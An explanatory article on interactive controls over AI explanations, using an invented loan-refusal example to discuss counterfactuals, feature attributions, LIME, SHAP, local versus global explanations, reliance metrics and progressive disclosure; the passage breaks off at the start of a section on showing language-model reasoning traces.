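# User control over AI explanations: approving, rejecting, constraining and choosing the level of detail

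## What a control over an explanation changes

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research concerned with telling people why a system produced a particular output. Any information a system gives for that purpose counts as an explanation, whether or not it is accurate. Most explanations are static, meaning the system displays one account of its output for the user to read. Some systems let the user ask for an explanation or a longer one, restrict what goes into it, choose how detailed it is, approve it, or reject it. Each of these is a control, meaning a user action that changes the explanation, the model behind it, or what happens to the output.

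Controls that look alike on screen can change different things. They also differ in whether they help people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. This is easy to confuse with whether people like having them.

### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that uses five features. The bank approves anyone who reaches 50 points, and an average applicant gets 58. Ana gets 38, and the bank refuses her. (The bank, the model and the numbers are invented.)

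| Feature | Ana | Average applicant | Points in the model | Share in Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,900 | +1 per €100 | −5 |
| Monthly repayments on other debts | €700 | €350 | −2 per €100 | −7 |
| Time in current job | 2 years | 4 years | +1 per year | −2 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | 2 | 0.5 | −6 each | −9 |
| Amount requested | €15,000 | €18,000 | −1 per €1,000 | +3 |

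The last column is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. The five shares add up to −20, the difference between the model's output for Ana and its output for the average applicant. This model is so simple that anyone can read the shares off it, but software has to estimate them for a complicated model.

A counterfactual explanation instead gives a changed version of the input, as close to the original as possible, that would have received a different output. Ana is 12 points short, and two missed payments took exactly 12 points off her score, so one counterfactual is "with no missed payments, you would have got the loan". She would also have got it if she had cut her monthly repayments to €100, asked for €3,000, or made smaller changes to both, with repayments of €400 and a loan of €9,000. Which of these is closest depends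 on how the system weighs a euro of debt against a missed payment. Suppose the system returns the one about missed payments.

Attributions and counterfactuals can highlight different features. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) notes that a feature with a large weight in an attribution may not be one that changes the decision. The amount Ana requested counted in her favour, yet asking for less is one of her ways to get approved. Her short time in the job counted against her, but she would need twelve more years there to make up the gap. A weakness of counterfactuals is that some describe changes nobody can make. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) also gives a loan example, in which an applicant benefits more from learning how a different income would matter than how living in another country would. Counterfactuals that nobody can act on can still be useful, because asking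 "what if I were male?" can expose discrimination.

The bank could also send Ana a one-sentence rationale: "We refused your application because you recently missed payments and already repay a lot each month." This is the easiest of the three to read, but it leaves out three features and all the numbers. Ana also cannot check its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. A language model with no access to the scoring could write the same sentence from just her file and the word "refused".

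### Four things a control can act on

If Ana could press a button labelled "Reject this explanation" under the counterfactual about missed payments, the effect would depend on what the bank's programmers had connected the button to.

If the button acts on the display, it closes the panel or replaces it with the attribution or the rationale. Ana's score is still 38, and she has not lodged an objection, though she may well believe she has.

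The button could instead change how the system generates the explanation. Pressing it would then prevent the counterfactual from changing missed payments, since Ana can't go back and pay on time. The search runs again and returns the €400 in repayments and the €9,000 loan. Ana can use this explanation, but the model hasn't changed and the refusal stands.

A button that changes the model has wider effects, and the bank would more likely give it to its loan officers than to applicants. Suppose an officer presses it to object that missed payments count for too much, and the system lowers the penalty from 6 points to 3. Ana rises to 44 and still doesn't get the loan. Another applicant, with one missed payment and an old score of 47, rises to 50 and gets one, although nobody has looked at that file. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) surveys systems that use people's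 responses to explanations to improve a model, because these responses provide richer feedback than labels alone.

Last, the button could act on the decision. Pressing it opens an appeal, a person at the bank learns that Ana was in hospital when she missed both payments, and Ana gets her money. The model has not changed and would refuse an identical applicant tomorrow. In *From explainable to interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) found that most research concentrates on explaining how AI systems operate and only sometimes lets users contest their decisions.

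Chromik and Butz (2021), in *Human-XAI Interaction*, reviewed 91 publications and distinguished interaction as dialogue from interaction as control. In dialogue, the user asks and the system answers, but the AI's behaviour stays the same. In control, the user's response changes the AI's behaviour. Ana's new counterfactual is dialogue, and the officer's lower penalty is control. Her appeal fits neither category very well because it changes the outcome without changing the explanation or the model, yet it may be the only one of the four that matters to the person refused.

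### Seven follow-up actions, and a review of 48 studies

Weld and Bansal (2018) made the best-known early case for giving users such controls in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. They argue that brevity conflicts with accuracy, because an explanation short enough to understand leaves out part of what produced the output, and a complete one is too long to follow. No single compromise suits everybody, since a house buyer whose mortgage application was rejected over a credit score has different concerns from an engineer debugging the scoring software. They therefore proposed letting people explore beyond an initial explanation until they are satisfied, and listed seven ways to do so. The table applies each of these to Ana's loan and sorts them by what they act on.

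| Follow-up action | In the loan case | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Change the comparison | "Why a refusal, and not a smaller loan?" | Generation |
| Ask for more detail, perhaps for one group only | "Show me how this works for people with missed payments" | Generation |
| Ask what the decision rests on | See the past loans that most influenced the model here | Generation |
| Query the sensitivity | "What is the smallest change that would get me approved?" | Generation |
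| Change the vocabulary | Replace income and repayments with the ratio between them | Generation |
| Change the input | Run the application again with one missed payment | Generation, or the decision |
| Adjust the model | Lower the penalty for a missed payment | The model |

Five of the seven controls only recompute the explanation. Changing the input is harder to classify. A what-if change is only an experiment on the model, but Weld and Bansal also considered people who dispute the facts, such as a driver telling an officer that a court had overturned one of his drink-driving convictions. If the bank accepts Ana's proof that one of her recorded missed payments never happened, the same edit corrects her file, and the bank has to decide again.

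Adjusting a model through its explanation is technically difficult when the explanation is separate from the model. In Ana's case the points in the table are the model, so an officer who changes one of them changes the model. Weld and Bansal describe a medical model of a similar additive form, which predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because asthma patients get prompt and aggressive treatment. A doctor who spots this can set the asthma term to zero. A deep neural network has no such list of terms, so explanation software typically shows the user a simpler model that imitates the network for cases close to the one being explained. An edit to the simpler model does not determine how to edit the network. Weld and Bansal thought a general method for translating such edits was unlikely, but they hoped it would be possible for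 particular kinds of model.

Their list was a proposal, illustrated with an imagined conversation about software that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. Five years later, Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations, and grouped the techniques by their role in a user's thinking. Selective techniques let the user choose which information to look at, mutable ones let the user change an input or a setting and see the result, and dialogic ones work by question and answer. Ana uses a selective technique when she opens the row on missed payments to read more, a mutable one when she forbids the counterfactual to use missed payments, and a dialogic one when she types "why not a smaller loan?"

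This grouping is separate from the sorting by target. A slider is mutable whether it alters Ana's counterfactual or the bank's penalty for missed payments, so a designer needs both classifications to describe what the user does and what the system does in response.

According to Bertrand and colleagues, the evidence is unclear on whether interactive explanations help. Across the 48 studies they reviewed, these explanations made systems seem more useful and improved the joint performance of person and AI, but people took longer over their work. The studies conflicted on mental effort and overconfidence. Overconfidence can accompany better performance. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will do better on average, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Researchers therefore need finer measures than average performance to detect overconfidence.

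### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Trust is what a person feels or believes about a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain the difference with the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust him and still conclude that following his advice is her best option, or trust him in general and decide that this time he is wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may similarly accept what an AI system recommends despite reservations about it.

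Users' reported trust in an AI is only loosely connected to how often they agree with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a trust questionnaire with how often they went along with the AI's advice, and found a correlation of 0.425, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants who made more use of the evidence behind the advice tended to report less trust. One of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A designer who judges designs by trust scores could therefore discard one that succeeds in getting users to check the evidence.

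Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 skin-lesion images each, with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. After each case, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance on the cases the participant had seen. They found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. They also found that participants barely distinguished between the three questions, with correlations between the answers of 0.87 to 0.93.

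Averaging ratings over many cases can also hide whether participants can tell good predictions from bad ones. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a participant who answers 70 every time is perfectly calibrated on average, even though they haven't distinguished any good predictions from bad ones. Participants' behaviour in individual cases shows this ability better.

### Deciding twice

Studies of reliance on AI usually have people make a decision, show them the AI's advice, and have them decide again. This design comes from older research on how people use human advisers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this design.

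When an answer can only be right or wrong, each case has eight possible combinations, because the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four combinations in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If a loan officer and the model both think a bad loan is good, and the officer sticks to that, nobody can tell whether the advice did any harm. The researchers calculate two ratios from the four combinations in which the person and the AI initially disagree.

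Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1. A score below 1 on the first means that people rejected some correct advice (underreliance), and a score below 1 on the second means that they accepted some wrong advice (overreliance).

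An invented example shows why both are needed. A bank takes 100 old loans that it granted, so it knows who repaid. Its officers judge each file, see the model's recommendation, and judge again. The officers' first judgments are right on 65 files, and the model is right on 70. Both are right on 45 files and both are wrong on 10, which leaves 25 where only the model is right and 20 where only the officers are. In this example, officers never change an answer that the model agrees with. The bank tries three interfaces: the recommendation alone, a fluent and confident explanation, and an explanation laid out so that officers can check it against the file.

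| Interface | Switched to the right answer, of 25 | Kept the right answer, of 20 | Final answers that match the model's | Final answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 10 (40%) | 14 (70%) | 71 | 69 |
| Confident explanation | 20 (80%) | 6 (30%) | 89 | 71 |
| Checkable explanation | 15 (60%) | 17 (85%) | 73 | 77 |

The confident explanation makes officers defer to the model more often without making them better at judging when they should. When the model contradicts them, officers given the bare recommendation defer 40% of the time if the model is right and 30% if it is wrong. With the confident explanation, the figures are 80% and 70%, so the gap is still ten points. Anyone who measured only agreement or accuracy would miss this and report a success, because the confident explanation raises agreement with the model by 18 files and correct answers by two. With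 the checkable explanation, officers defer 60% of the time when the model is right and 15% when it is wrong, a gap of 45 points, even though overall agreement hardly changes.

The two extra correct answers from the confident explanation are due entirely to the mix of files. If the 25 and the 20 were swapped and the percentages stayed the same, the bank would get two fewer correct answers in every hundred. Schemmer and colleagues also propose a yes-or-no test, which counts reliance as appropriate if the person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The confident explanation also passes this test, with 71 correct answers in every hundred against 65 for the person alone and 70 for the AI alone. A bank can use the test to judge whether the combination is worth having, but it is too blunt for a question about discrimination.

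### What the ratios look like in real studies

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Everyone saw 16 reviews, with AI advice that was wrong on half of them, and one group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that may be due to chance.

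They read the 71.9% in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems generous, because the group gave way to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which is almost no difference. Its members may simply have been reluctant to change their minds. The highlighted words widened the gap to about eight points, a modest gain on a task where people hardly do better than guessing.

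Trust did not follow the same pattern as discrimination in this experiment. The explanations did not change trust scores, which stayed at about 4.4 out of 7. Participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they accepted more of both its correct and its incorrect advice, much as with the confident explanation at the bank.

Other experiments show the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (for self-reliance, somewhere between 1% and 25% lower), but the direction is clear enough. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several types of data. Written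 explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations' effect on following advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. According to the paper, the higher score should not be read as people getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

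Many studies report less than this. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported the share of decisions that agreed with the AI, and eight reported the share that people changed after seeing its advice. Both measures are calculated without considering whether the advice was correct.

The two-decision design has drawbacks. People who have already committed to an answer may stick to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment. Making people think before they see advice can also reduce overreliance by itself, so the procedure can alter the behaviour it is meant to measure. Outside the laboratory, a busy loan officer may never form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. The evidence is also limited because 20 of the 22 studies used people without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI.

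### Separating control from information

Even good measures of reliance don't show what caused an improvement. Suppose the bank gives half its officers sliders that rerun the counterfactual under different restrictions, and gives the other half a single fixed counterfactual for each file. The officers with sliders then predict the model's decisions better. They had control over the explanation, but they also saw that lower repayments, a smaller loan or a higher income would each have got Ana approved, while their colleagues read only one sentence about missed payments. Either the control or the extra information could explain the improvement.

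Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, argue that many comparisons of static and interactive explanations vary the amount of information along with the amount of control. The results they collect are also inconsistent. In a study of student admissions, sliders on the explanation improved people's understanding but slowed them down. In an insurance study, people were more satisfied with an interactive display but understood the algorithm no better. Because information and control varied together, it is hard to tell how much control contributed to either result.

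The remedy is informational parity, which means that every group can obtain the same information and the groups differ only in who controls it. Kölmel and colleagues aimed for this in an experiment with 64 people. All of them could request new counterfactuals as often as they liked, while the settings used to generate the counterfactuals stayed fixed, varied at random or followed the participant's choices.

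If the officers with sliders did better because they saw more counterfactuals, the bank could print three on every file instead of providing sliders, but this would achieve little if what helped was choosing them. Parity equalises only the information available to people. If control leads someone to look at more of it, that counts as an effect of the control, so such experiments need to log what participants looked at.

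When a control changes the model itself, it is harder to ensure that people with and without the control use the same model. Once a loan officer has lowered the penalty for missed payments, she is working with a different and perhaps better model than her colleagues. Her decisions may then improve because the model changed rather than because she had control over it. An experimenter can separate the two effects by giving her corrected model to other officers who did not help correct it.

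## Local and global explanations, and the levels between them

The attribution, the counterfactual and the one-sentence rationale that Ana's bank could send her are local explanations, because each explains one output for one input. An auditor at the bank who wants to know how much missed payments count across all applicants would need a global explanation, which covers how a model behaves over all its inputs. Explanations of a group, such as everyone who has missed a payment, fall between the two. Granularity means both how much an explanation covers and how detailed it is, from a summary to individual steps or single words.

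Some systems let users change the level of explanation, but a local and a global explanation of the same model can lead a reader to opposite conclusions even when both are correct.

### How software makes a local explanation

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is a widely used way to explain single outputs of a complicated model. It works on any model because it only feeds in inputs and records the outputs. Suppose a classifier sorts forum posts by topic, Christianity or atheism, and a user asks why it labelled one post "atheism".

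1. LIME turns the post into a list of words, each either present or absent. The classifier may use something far less readable internally, but the explanation will use words.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, sometimes a few and sometimes most of them.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original post.
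5. It fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's outputs from the words that remain. Errors on the closest copies count the most.

The simple model is a weighted sum of at most K words, and those weights are the explanation that the user sees. In symbols, f is the classifier, x the original post, z an altered copy, z′ the list of words left in that copy, and h a candidate for the simple model. LIME looks for the h that minimises

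L + Ω(h), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − h(z′))²

L measures how badly h imitates the classifier near the original post. Ω(h) penalises complexity, and here it is zero for up to K words and infinite for more. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a width the designer sets. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at distance 2σ counts about 2%. With a larger σ, the explanation describes a wider neighbourhood. "Local" is therefore a matter of degree, and users can't tell from the weights on their screen which width the designer picked.

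K is an obvious setting to let users control. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that it could be as large as the user can handle, though they kept it constant in their experiments. A "show more words" button would repeat the last step with a larger K, which can change the weights of words already shown. Users could also change the neighbourhood, but each new set of copies requires running the model thousands of times. In 2016, explaining one prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image-recognition network.

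LIME can't explain some kinds of behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", LIME can't show this by hiding patches of the image, because the tint is everywhere. If a model's output is highly non-linear even among close copies of the input, no weighted sum will fit it well. But LIME can estimate how good the fit is, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users that estimate.

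The forum classifier, one of their own examples, was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. But the explanation of a single post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. One local explanation was enough to raise the suspicion that the classifier relied on irrelevant words, but confirming it required a count over the whole training set.

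### Three ways to explain a whole model

The simplest global explanation is an average of local ones. SHAP, another common method, estimates shares like those in Ana's table. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes the global version of SHAP as an average of these values. A plain average would be useless at Ana's bank, because the shares for income cancel to zero over all applicants, however much income matters. Ana's income is €500 below average, which lowers her score by 5 points, while an income €500 above average raises an applicant's score by 5. Software therefore usually ignores the signs before averaging. The result ranks features by how far they move scores, but doesn't show in which direction.

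Another option is a surrogate, a small, readable model trained to imitate the complicated one. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) lists decision trees among the usual choices. A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in a prediction, such as "Any missed payments?" followed by "Repayments above €500 a month?" The surrogate learns from the model's outputs, not from who actually repaid, because it should reproduce the model's mistakes too. If the tree agrees with the bank's model on 92% of applicants, it is a decent summary, but Ana could be among the other 8%, and she couldn't tell from the tree.

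The software can also choose a set of representative cases and explain each one. Ribeiro and colleagues do this with SP-LIME, a companion method to LIME, which selects cases that cover as much of the model's behaviour as possible without repeating each other. Each added case contributes less as the set's coverage grows. Cases are concrete and easy to discuss, but the reader has to work out the general pattern.

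### One feature, three answers

Suppose a second bank scores applicants on only two things. One is x, the number of years by which the repayment period they want exceeds the average (negative if it is shorter). The other is g, which is +1 for homeowners and −1 for renters. Half the applicants are homeowners, both groups ask for the same range of periods, and the score is

f(x, g) = x · g

A homeowner who wants three years more than average scores 3, and a renter who wants the same scores −3.

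| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How would an extra year change this homeowner's score? | Local effect of x when g = +1 | +1 |
| How would an extra year change this renter's score? | Local effect of x when g = −1 | −1 |
| How would the average score change if everyone took an extra year? | Average of +1 and −1 | 0 |
| How far does an extra year move a score, up or down? | Average of 1 and 1, ignoring signs | 1 |

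All four answers are correct, but each can mislead someone with a different question. A homeowner who sees +1 may advise a friend who rents to ask for a longer loan. An auditor who sees 0 may conclude that the model doesn't use the repayment period, although every applicant's score depends on it. The 1 shows that the period matters, but a hurried reader could mistake it for +1.

This zero arises because the effect of income at the second bank reverses between groups. At Ana's bank, by contrast, an extra €100 of income adds one point for everybody, so the average effect of income is +1 even though the shares average out to zero. A signed average near zero beside a large unsigned one suggests such a reversal, so a system that displays both gives users a reason to look further.

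A surrogate can miss the reversal too. The best weighted sum of x and g over all applicants gives both a weight of zero and predicts 0 for everyone. A decision tree that split homeowners from renters and then split on the period would capture the reversal. But the usual method grows a tree one split at a time, choosing whichever helps most immediately, and here neither split helps by itself. Two representative cases would show the reversal if they happened to be a homeowner and a renter who want the same period.

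### Rules and named groups

Labelling an explanation with its scope is an easy precaution. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a label makes clear that glucose mattered most for this patient and not necessarily for others. The paper also argues that labels may not be enough, because a designer can't list everything an explanation leaves open, and a label only helps users who understand it and know what to do with it.

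A rule can include the conditions under which it holds. Ma mentions anchors, which are if-then rules that almost determine the model's output regardless of the other features. At Ana's bank, one might be "if an applicant has missed at least two payments and repays at least €700 a month, the model refuses". How far to trust the rule depends on its coverage, the proportion of applicants who meet the conditions (say 4%), and its precision, the proportion of those applicants whom the model refuses (say 97%). Somebody with a very high income could still reach 50 points. An officer with a new file can check whether the rule applies to it, but would have to guess whether a list of Ana's shares does. LORE, a method that State and colleagues included in their study, gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite decision.

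Rules can also range from local to global. Adding conditions to a rule narrows its coverage and tends to raise its precision. A rule that includes every detail in Ana's file is in effect a local explanation, while a rule with no conditions covers everybody but gives only the bank's overall refusal rate. A slider for minimum precision would let a user move between these extremes.

Alternatively, the user names a group and the software recalculates the averages, or fits a new surrogate, for that group alone. If an auditor at the second bank selects renters, the effect of an extra year is −1 for every one of them. If she selects people under 30 and half of them rent, the average is 0 again. This helps only users who already suspect which characteristic separates the applicants. It also works badly for small groups, because an average over a dozen applicants can be mostly chance.

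Naming a group can also change the comparison without the user noticing. Ana's two missed payments lower her score by 9 points compared with the average applicant, who has missed half a payment, but they make no difference compared with a group whose members have missed two on average. An interface that switched the comparison along with the group would correctly show a zero next to the feature that lowered her score the most. The display needs to name the group it compares her with.

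### Overestimating what a few cases reveal

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for this bias in people who had only local explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. Colours showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Participants could load another 16 requests, or invent one and watch the estimate change as they edited it. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves. Everyone received the same local explanations and could not switch to a global one.

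After exploring the table, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results.

| | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding after exploring | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Understanding after seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Participants whose rating fell | 63% | 72% |
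| Correct answers out of 8 (guessing gives 1.86) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

The online participants had rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations. The explanations made them more confident, and the test left them less confident than at the start. Writing a description led 48% of the moderated participants to lower their ratings, but only 25% of the online participants. Most of the online group revised their opinion only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong. They had also spent less than four minutes exploring, compared with almost ten in the moderated group. Giving users a box to explain the model in their own words may do little for people in a hurry.

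Some of the mistakes resemble the homeowner's advice to her friend. One participant noticed that the model rated self-employed people in rural areas as high risk, but missed that another feature was contributing to the estimate. Others assumed that if a feature raised the risk in one request, more of it would always raise the risk further. No group took the test without explanations or with a global explanation, so the experiment can't show that a global view would have prevented any of these mistakes. Chromik and colleagues measured confidence and understanding, but not whether participants relied on good estimates and rejected bad ones.

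### Switching between local and global

Switching between local and global explanations changes how the system generates the explanation, or only what it displays if it has already prepared both. Drilling down is a more gradual version of the same control. An auditor clicks on a feature in the global chart, sees the cases behind the average, and opens one. At the second bank, clicking on the zero would show a column of +1s and −1s. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* proposes connecting local and global SHAP explanations through interaction and written narratives, because even machine-learning experts have trouble interpreting the charts.

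It is less clear whether people judge outputs better with one level than with another. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a system that recommends computer-science papers. Its global explanation was a sidebar with the 80 terms most related to the user's feed, and each local explanation gave two to four terms behind one recommended paper. Thirty researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their own. Half of them tried the local and global versions in turn, and the other half had both together. The experimenters assigned the level, but participants chose when to open an explanation. People with both were more confident that they could explain how the feed should change, but neither this difference nor any other was statistically significant after correction for the number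 of comparisons.

In that first experiment, the terms in a local explanation were not always the most influential ones, because the designers had deliberately added some randomness. Users could raise or lower the weight of any term they saw, but accurate explanations kept repeating the same few terms, which left little to adjust. Designers may therefore have a reason to make an explanation less faithful when users control the model through it. Participants who also had the global sidebar wanted less variety in the terms, although that result was not significant after the correction either.

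A second experiment, with another 30 researchers, came closer to measuring whether people can recognise wrong outputs. Each participant judged six recommendations, three of which were irrelevant, and said how confident they were. They also predicted how the system would rank three more papers, including a relevant one that it had wrongly put near the bottom. No version made people measurably better at either task.

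One feed, on misinformation in social media, had drifted towards coronavirus and neglected other kinds of misinformation. "Covid" stood out in the global list, whereas people with only local explanations had to notice it under one paper after another. On this feed, people with the global explanation alone finished both tasks faster than people with both explanations. This is only a hint, because the comparison involved just 22 people and Radensky and colleagues had not planned it in advance. In a small follow-up with time limits, no version clearly helped people spot the system's errors. These results can't be used to calculate the two reliance ratios, because nobody recorded participants' judgments before and after they saw the system's advice.

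### Preferring a level and understanding it

A strong preference for one level of explanation doesn't always show which level people understand best. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) asked people to read explanations of an AI's predictions about coronary heart disease. The local version gave the one rule in a decision tree that applied to the patient. The global version listed every rule in the tree that leads to "high risk" and named the one the patient met. The experimenters also used a plain list of important features from SHAP. Each of the 49 participants in the analysis saw five explanations, and the experimenters set the level every time.

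Participants rated, among other things, whether an explanation helped them understand how the model would behave for another patient. They also marked which features the model used, and the researchers counted their errors.

| Explanation | Rated understanding of other cases (0 to 1) | Features marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 0.66 | 12% |
| Local rule, smaller tree | 0.71 | 7% |
| Local rule, larger tree | 0.67 | 13% |
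| All high-risk rules, smaller tree | 0.72 | 19% |
| All high-risk rules, larger tree | 0.74 | 30% |

The explanation with the highest rating also produced the most errors, though the differences between the ratings were small enough to be due to chance. A single rule about one patient gives very little information about the next patient, yet participants rated it almost as highly for that purpose as the full list. The comparison of errors is somewhat unfair to the global version, because participants had to pick out the features of the whole tree and not just those in one rule. Participants had trouble with the wording at both levels. In the harder cases, about half of them or more overlooked features introduced with "even if".

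Sivaprasad and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the participants into three groups. Eleven people strongly preferred local explanations and understood them well. Another 22 rated global explanations highest by a small margin, and 16 strongly preferred global explanations but criticised how they were written. These differences warrant some caution because the algorithm used the same ratings and scores to form the groups. All three groups made more errors with global explanations. A system that gave everyone their preferred level would therefore give the two larger groups, 38 of the 49 participants, the version they were more likely to misread. The study did not test whether the explanations led anyone to accept or reject a prediction.

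By contrast, legal experts tended to favour local explanations when State and colleagues showed them explanations of a refused loan. The researchers wanted to know whether such explanations satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, which lets people contest certain fully automated decisions. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and each saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals and a pair of LORE rules. Those who stated a preference favoured the local explanations and complained that the global chart contained nothing about the customer. In six follow-up interviews, the two experts who discussed the choice of level wanted both, and one expert argued for layers that the customer could click through.

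There were few experts, and they gave only opinions, on explanations that the researchers had picked, but their reasons are still useful. A slim majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest a decision, but they did not think the counterfactuals would help her check whether it was lawful and fair. That seems right, because Ana can use her own file to argue that the bank got her payments wrong, but she would need an explanation that compares groups to find out whether the bank treats women worse than men.

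### Choosing how much detail to open

A user can also ask for more detail about a single output. The common design for this is progressive disclosure, which Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, defines as showing the most important options first and the specialised ones only on request. He expects it to matter even more for AI answers and long-running agents than for settings screens. For explanations, it usually means a short account with buttons that open longer ones. Clicking a button may trigger a new calculation or just reveal existing text.

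*Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender of scientific papers with three levels of explanation. The basic level shows the user's five main interests and colours the keywords in each paper to match them. A "WHY?" button opens the intermediate level, which shows how similar each keyword is to each interest. From there, a "HOW?" button opens the advanced level, a flowchart of the recommendation algorithm. This last step adds detail, but it also shifts the explanation from why a particular paper was recommended to how the system works in general.

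Fourteen students and researchers tried the system and then gave interviews. They operated the buttons themselves but had been asked to look at all three levels, so their clicks don't show which levels they would have opened unprompted. They were then asked which level was best for which purpose.

| | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the best sense of transparency | 2 | 4 | 8 |
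| Gave the best sense of trust | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Was enough to decide whether a paper is relevant | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Most people would make decisions using a different level from the one that made the system seem most transparent. Most said they would open the flowchart at least once, but not often. Computer scientists tended to skip its details because they thought they already knew how such an algorithm works, while some people without that background wanted more explanation of its technical terms. Designers who reserve the advanced level for experts may therefore be withholding it from the people more interested in it.

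All 14 participants wanted to keep the ability to choose the explanation level. It is unknown whether this helped them pick better papers, because Guesmi and colleagues did not measure reliance or accuracy and had no comparison group, such as people who got the same levels without choosing them.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) compared versions of an explanation in a study with 32 participants. The explanations were global because they described a model's training data. According to a project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, the researchers randomly assigned each person a summary or a detailed explanation of a property recommender, presented either all at once or step by step. Participants in the step-by-step versions controlled the pace, but not the amount of detail available to them.

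The paper reports that detailed explanations increased trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding, and that people preferred them although they took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that effort, but it made people feel they were learning more. According to the project page, however, people preferred the summaries, and those who received the detailed explanation in steps reported about as little effort as those who received a summary. Where the two conflict, the published paper is the safer source.

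The page also describes a less subjective test, in which participants wrote critiques of the recommender. Those with the detailed, step-by-step version wrote the best critiques. Those who received the same detail all at once did not consistently outperform those with a summary. This is weak evidence, since each version had only about eight participants. The study also did not test whether people rejected particular bad recommendations, which is different from criticising a system in general.

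## How much of a language model's reasoning to show

Many language models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the answer. An agent, which is a language model that also takes actions such as opening web pages, leaves a record of its steps too. A trace can run to thousands of words, so somebody has to decide how much of it the user sees.

Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether Ana can afford a new loan. Ana earns €2,400 a month and already repays €700. The loan would add €320, and the bank caps total repayments at 40% of income.

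| Level | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
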